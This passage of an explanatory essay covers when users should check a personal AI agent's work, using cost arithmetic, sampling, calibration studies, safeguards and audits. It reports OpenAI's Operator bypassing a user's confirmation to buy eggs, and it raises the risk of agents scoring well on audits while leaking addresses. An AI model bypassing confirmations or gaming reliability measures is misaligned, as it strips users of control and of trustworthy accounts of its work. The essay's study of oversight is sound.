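|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date on a flight confirmation | 0.5% | 95% | $200 | $0.04 | $0.95 |
| Items in a grocery order | 5% | 80% | $10 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Whether a cheaper hotel room was available | 20% | 60% | $30 | $7.50 | $3.60 |
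| A message containing a home address, before it goes out | 2% | 90% | $1,000 | $0.25 | $18.00 |

The date and the address are worth checking every time. The hotel search has the highest error rate, but it isn't worth checking every time because the user would have to spend half an hour repeating it.

The $1,000 for the address is a guess, since it is hard to put a dollar value on a stranger coming to the user's home. But the user doesn't need an exact figure, because the check would be worth 25 cents even if the loss were only $14.

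### Random checks

Checking a series of errands also shows how often an agent fails. If a user reviews *k* randomly chosen errands, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p* × *h*)ᵏ

Each review finds an error with probability *p* × *h*, so the expression in brackets is the chance that one review finds nothing. If the agent fails at 5% of errands, a reader who catches every error has a 64% chance of finding at least one in 20 reviews, but the chance falls to 40% if the reader misses half of the errors.

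| Errands reviewed | 5% fail, reader catches all | 5% fail, reader catches half | 1% fail, reader catches all | 1% fail, reader catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 45% | 26% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 95% | 70% | 45% |

Twenty reviews without an error are therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Random checks are better at exposing an agent that fails often. If an agent fails at 30% of its errands, a reader who misses half of the errors still has a 96% chance of finding at least one in 20 reviews.

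The user has to choose which errands to check without regard to how the results look, for example by rolling a die after each errand and checking it on a six. Checking only suspicious results gives a biased estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose 20 of an agent's 200 results look suspicious and six of those are wrong, as are four of the other 180. A user who checked only the suspicious results would estimate an error rate of 30%, when the actual rate is 5%.

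If a user checks only the 20 most suspicious of an agent's 200 results, and catches all six errors among them, they will find that 30% of the results they checked are wrong. If they assume the other results are equally bad, they will greatly underestimate the agent. If they assume the others are all correct, they will put the overall error rate at 3%, when it is 5%. They will also miss the four errors that looked fine, which may be of a different kind, such as overpriced rooms.

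Suspicious results are still worth checking, because they are more likely to be wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the user can check all of them and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the results. Here, 10% of the results are suspicious and 30% of those are wrong, while 2.2% of the other 90% are wrong, so the overall error rate is about 5% (10% × 30% + 90% × 2.2%).

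A random check can be worthwhile even when the errand is too cheap to justify the check on its own. If a $1 review reveals that the agent always orders the wrong size of coffee filters, the user can correct the instruction and avoid the mistake in every later order.

### Different tasks, new models and new permissions

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) gives everyday examples of trust that differs by task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, and trust her bank with her current account but not her life savings. The teacher may be less competent at teaching citizenship, while the bank may be equally competent with both accounts but she has more to lose with her savings. Similarly, a user might reasonably let an agent spend $20 unchecked but not $2,000, even if it is equally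 likely to make a mistake with either amount.

Separate records for each kind of errand help with this, but they go out of date. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a model update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't show, and that even small changes to its instructions can alter its behaviour. After an update, it would be sensible for the user to check as often as they did at the beginning until they have a new record, though they don't have to disregard everything they know about the agent. Systems that give agents more freedom as their record improves would need a similar restart.

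An agent's old record can be misleading after its permissions change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose Robb had first used "allow one time" and refused every message that contained his address. His sales would have gone well partly because of his refusals, so they would have been poor evidence of what Muse would do under "allow always". Similarly, an agent that could only draft emails has never sent one to the wrong person because it could not send any.

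### Measuring calibration

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI system, but the average answer doesn't show whether people rely on it at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used people's behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

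For example, suppose two users each give an agent 100 errands, and it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The first user accepts 81 of the correct results and 9 of the wrong ones. The second accepts 88 correct results and 2 wrong ones. Both accept 90 results in total and might give the same answer in a survey about trust. But the first accepts 90% of both the correct and the wrong results, while the second accepts about 98% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

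According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers report these two rates separately, while others use their sum or ratio. A ratio can be misleading. Someone who accepts 90% of correct work and 45% of wrong work has the same ratio as someone who accepts 20% and 10%, although the second person rejects most of the agent's correct work.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a more detailed method, in which people first give their own answer, then see the AI's and decide whether to change theirs. It produces two scores:

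- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's is correct.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer when it was correct and the AI's is wrong.

Both scores are 1 for someone who always makes the right choice. The method suits a doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion. It suits personal agents less well, because someone who delegates a hotel search usually has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. For personal agents, it is more practical to measure what share of the correct work and what share of the wrong work users accept. A result should count as accepted if the user acts on it without ever opening it.

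Researchers also have to know which errands went wrong, so they can plant errors or repeat the work to check it. They should consider the stakes too, because a user who lets a $3 mistake through to save five minutes may have made a sensible choice.

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed offer no dependable way to improve reliance. The review lists seven studies in which an intervention, such as an explanation, had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect, and six in which it had no explicit effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

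### How reliably agents repeat their work

A user's trust can match an agent's reliability only if someone has a good estimate of that reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in February 2026, argue that a single success rate leaves out too much. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into 12 measures:

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
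|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task turn out alike | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail | Calibration, discrimination, a score combining both |
| Safety | Whether it breaks rules, and how much harm results | Compliance, severity of harm |

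The score for consistency of outcomes comes from running each task several times, calculating (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. The score is 1 if, for each task, the agent succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt. If it succeeds in three of five attempts at every task, the score is 0.04.

Two agents with the same 60% success rate can be very different to use. If one always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, its user can learn which ones to give it. If the other succeeds at each task 60% of the time, one success is a much weaker reason to skip checking the same task next time.

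In the revised version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involved browsing, files and reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its work.

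Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on the general tasks. Even recent models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They usually coped with broken tools, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. Recent models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

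The paper's results on confidence matter most for deciding what to check. Calibration, or how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, or whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse.

An agent can be well calibrated and still not help its user choose what to check. If it fails at 10 of 100 errands and reports 90% confidence on every one, its confidence is right on average but doesn't show which errands are more likely to have failed. Suppose instead that it reports 98% confidence on 80 errands and 58% on the other 20, and succeeds at those rates. The 20 would contain about eight of the ten failures, so reviewing only those would cover most of the failures with a fifth of the checking.

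Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people delegate, and the researchers used one agent program for each. A language model judged the safety violations, and such judges can be lenient. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare but serious harm. Newer models may do better, but users would need repeated tests to know.

Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether showing users measured reliability would calibrate their trust better than the agent's own statements of confidence. Measured figures don't depend on the agent's self-assessment or on users noticing failures. But a success rate from airline tasks may not apply to selling a keyboard, and an average can't show which of today's tasks went wrong. People may also ignore an accurate figure.

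### Warning people who rely too much

An earlier experiment on warnings found some evidence that people ignore reliability figures shown to them. In Okamura and Yamada's (2020) *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants flew a simulated drone over roads and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could examine an image themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability.

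In a study by Okamura and Yamada, participants could inspect images themselves or choose an automatic inspection. The study defined overtrust as choosing the automatic inspection when the person would probably do better alone. During a storm, participants who inspected the images themselves were right about 86% of the time. The software warned participants who kept choosing the automatic inspection, except in a comparison group. Of the 194 people who took part, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis.

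| Warning | People | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups that received warnings significantly changed how often they inspected manually, but people who received no warning did not, although they could see the storm and the indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best and was the only warning that led to significantly more manual inspection than no warning.

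The message also helped people tell damaged roads from undamaged ones. Their sensitivity, a measure on which 0 means guessing, was 0.92 during the storm, compared with 0.38 without a warning. The differences in the share of correct results could be due to chance.

These results suggest that a reliability figure may need to come with advice at the moment of decision. But the comparison group was small, and Okamura and Yamada say people might have learned to use the indicator if the task had lasted longer. They also didn't test warnings given at the wrong time, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to ignore false alarms, as many do with routine approval requests.

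A similar warning for a personal agent would be harder to build. The researchers set the drone's reliability themselves and could estimate how well people would do without it. A company would have to know how often its agent fails at a particular errand and be willing to tell customers when not to use it.

### Other ways to limit the loss

Users can also protect themselves without reading traces, by making reviews cheaper or reducing what an error can cost.

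| Safeguard | What it changes | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | Lowers the cost of a check | Errors that the reviewer also fails to recognize |
| Independent expert | Raises the chance of catching an error | Preferences the user never stated |
| Spending limit | Caps the financial loss | Disclosures, and purchases within the limit |
| Reversible action | Reduces the loss | Errors nobody notices in time |
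| Refund | Returns some of the money | Errors nobody reports, and time spent on the claim |
| Provider liability | Shifts the loss and rewards prevention | Losses the user can't prove |

An automated reviewer can make even very small errands worth checking. If a check costs 2 cents instead of $1, and the other figures stay at 2% and 50%, the break-even loss falls from $100 to $2. But a second model may have the same weaknesses as the agent, as Rabanser and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of errands and a reviewer catches 80% of the failures, which leaves 1% of errands wrong. A second reviewer that independently catches 80% of the remaining failures would reduce this to 0.2%, but one that misses the same errors as the first would leave it at 1%.

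Simple rules don't share a model's mistakes, but they cover only what someone thought to forbid. For instance, software can hold every message that contains the user's address, but it will miss a message that describes the user's home as "the blue house opposite the school".

Spending limits work best when software outside the agent enforces them. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made a purchase. The Washington Post described the purchase as a dozen eggs for $31. Paying $1 to review a purchase that small would rarely be worthwhile, but a $20 limit on groceries would have blocked it. The user also needs a limit on total spending, because an agent could still make 30 bad purchases of $19 each.

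Reversible actions and refunds lower *L*, but only for errors that the user notices in time. Suppose a wrong booking costs $500, the user notices 60% of such errors in time, and the hotel then refunds 90% of the cost. The average loss from an error falls to $230. With *p* at 2% and *h* at 50%, a $1 review would still be worthwhile. If the user noticed every error in time, the average loss would be $50 and they could skip the review.

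Companies can be liable for what their AI systems tell customers. Rabanser and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

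This ruling concerned a company's own chatbot giving information to a customer, so it doesn't settle who pays when a personal agent makes a bad purchase for its user. The customer had read the advice himself and could compare it with the airline's policy. If an agent had read the advice and booked the flight out of his view, he might not have known he had a claim.

### Transparency and checks by others

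O'Neill doubts that people will place their trust better if they can see more, as many proposals assume. She was writing about British schools, hospitals and government, but her argument also applies to logs. Too much unsorted information can confuse people, and those who know that others will read their records may write them more blandly or less honestly. In her view, trust depends more on preventing deception than on ending secrecy, and people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to its source and check whether the source is reliable.

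O'Neill also observes that trust seems to have fallen while transparency increased. This is weaker support, because she doubts that the polls measure trust. People tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants, for example, and then complain when their operations are delayed.

O'Neill's argument fits the experiments in which people had detailed traces and still accepted wrong answers. Companies still have a reason to keep detailed records, because someone other than the user can check them. Similarly, she thinks public institutions should answer to independent people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence".

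An auditor can also examine far more errands than any one user. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 0.5% of errands. A user who reviews 20 errands and catches half of the errors in them has a 5% chance of finding one. An auditor who reviews 1,000 errands and catches 90% of the errors has a 99% chance. At $5 a review, the audit would cost $5,000, or half a cent for each of a million users.

Users who rely on an auditor to check an agent's actions have to trust the auditor. O'Neill accepts that no system of checks removes this problem, since the checkers also need checking. But one auditor may be easier to judge than thousands of hidden actions, especially if the agent's developer can't choose which tasks the auditor sees and other experts can repeat the audit.

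Audits can also change what developers aim for. O'Neill describes hospitals that concentrated on waiting lists because officials measured them, even where other things mattered more to patients. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. If an auditor counted only completed sales, an agent might score very well even if it sent the seller's address to every buyer.
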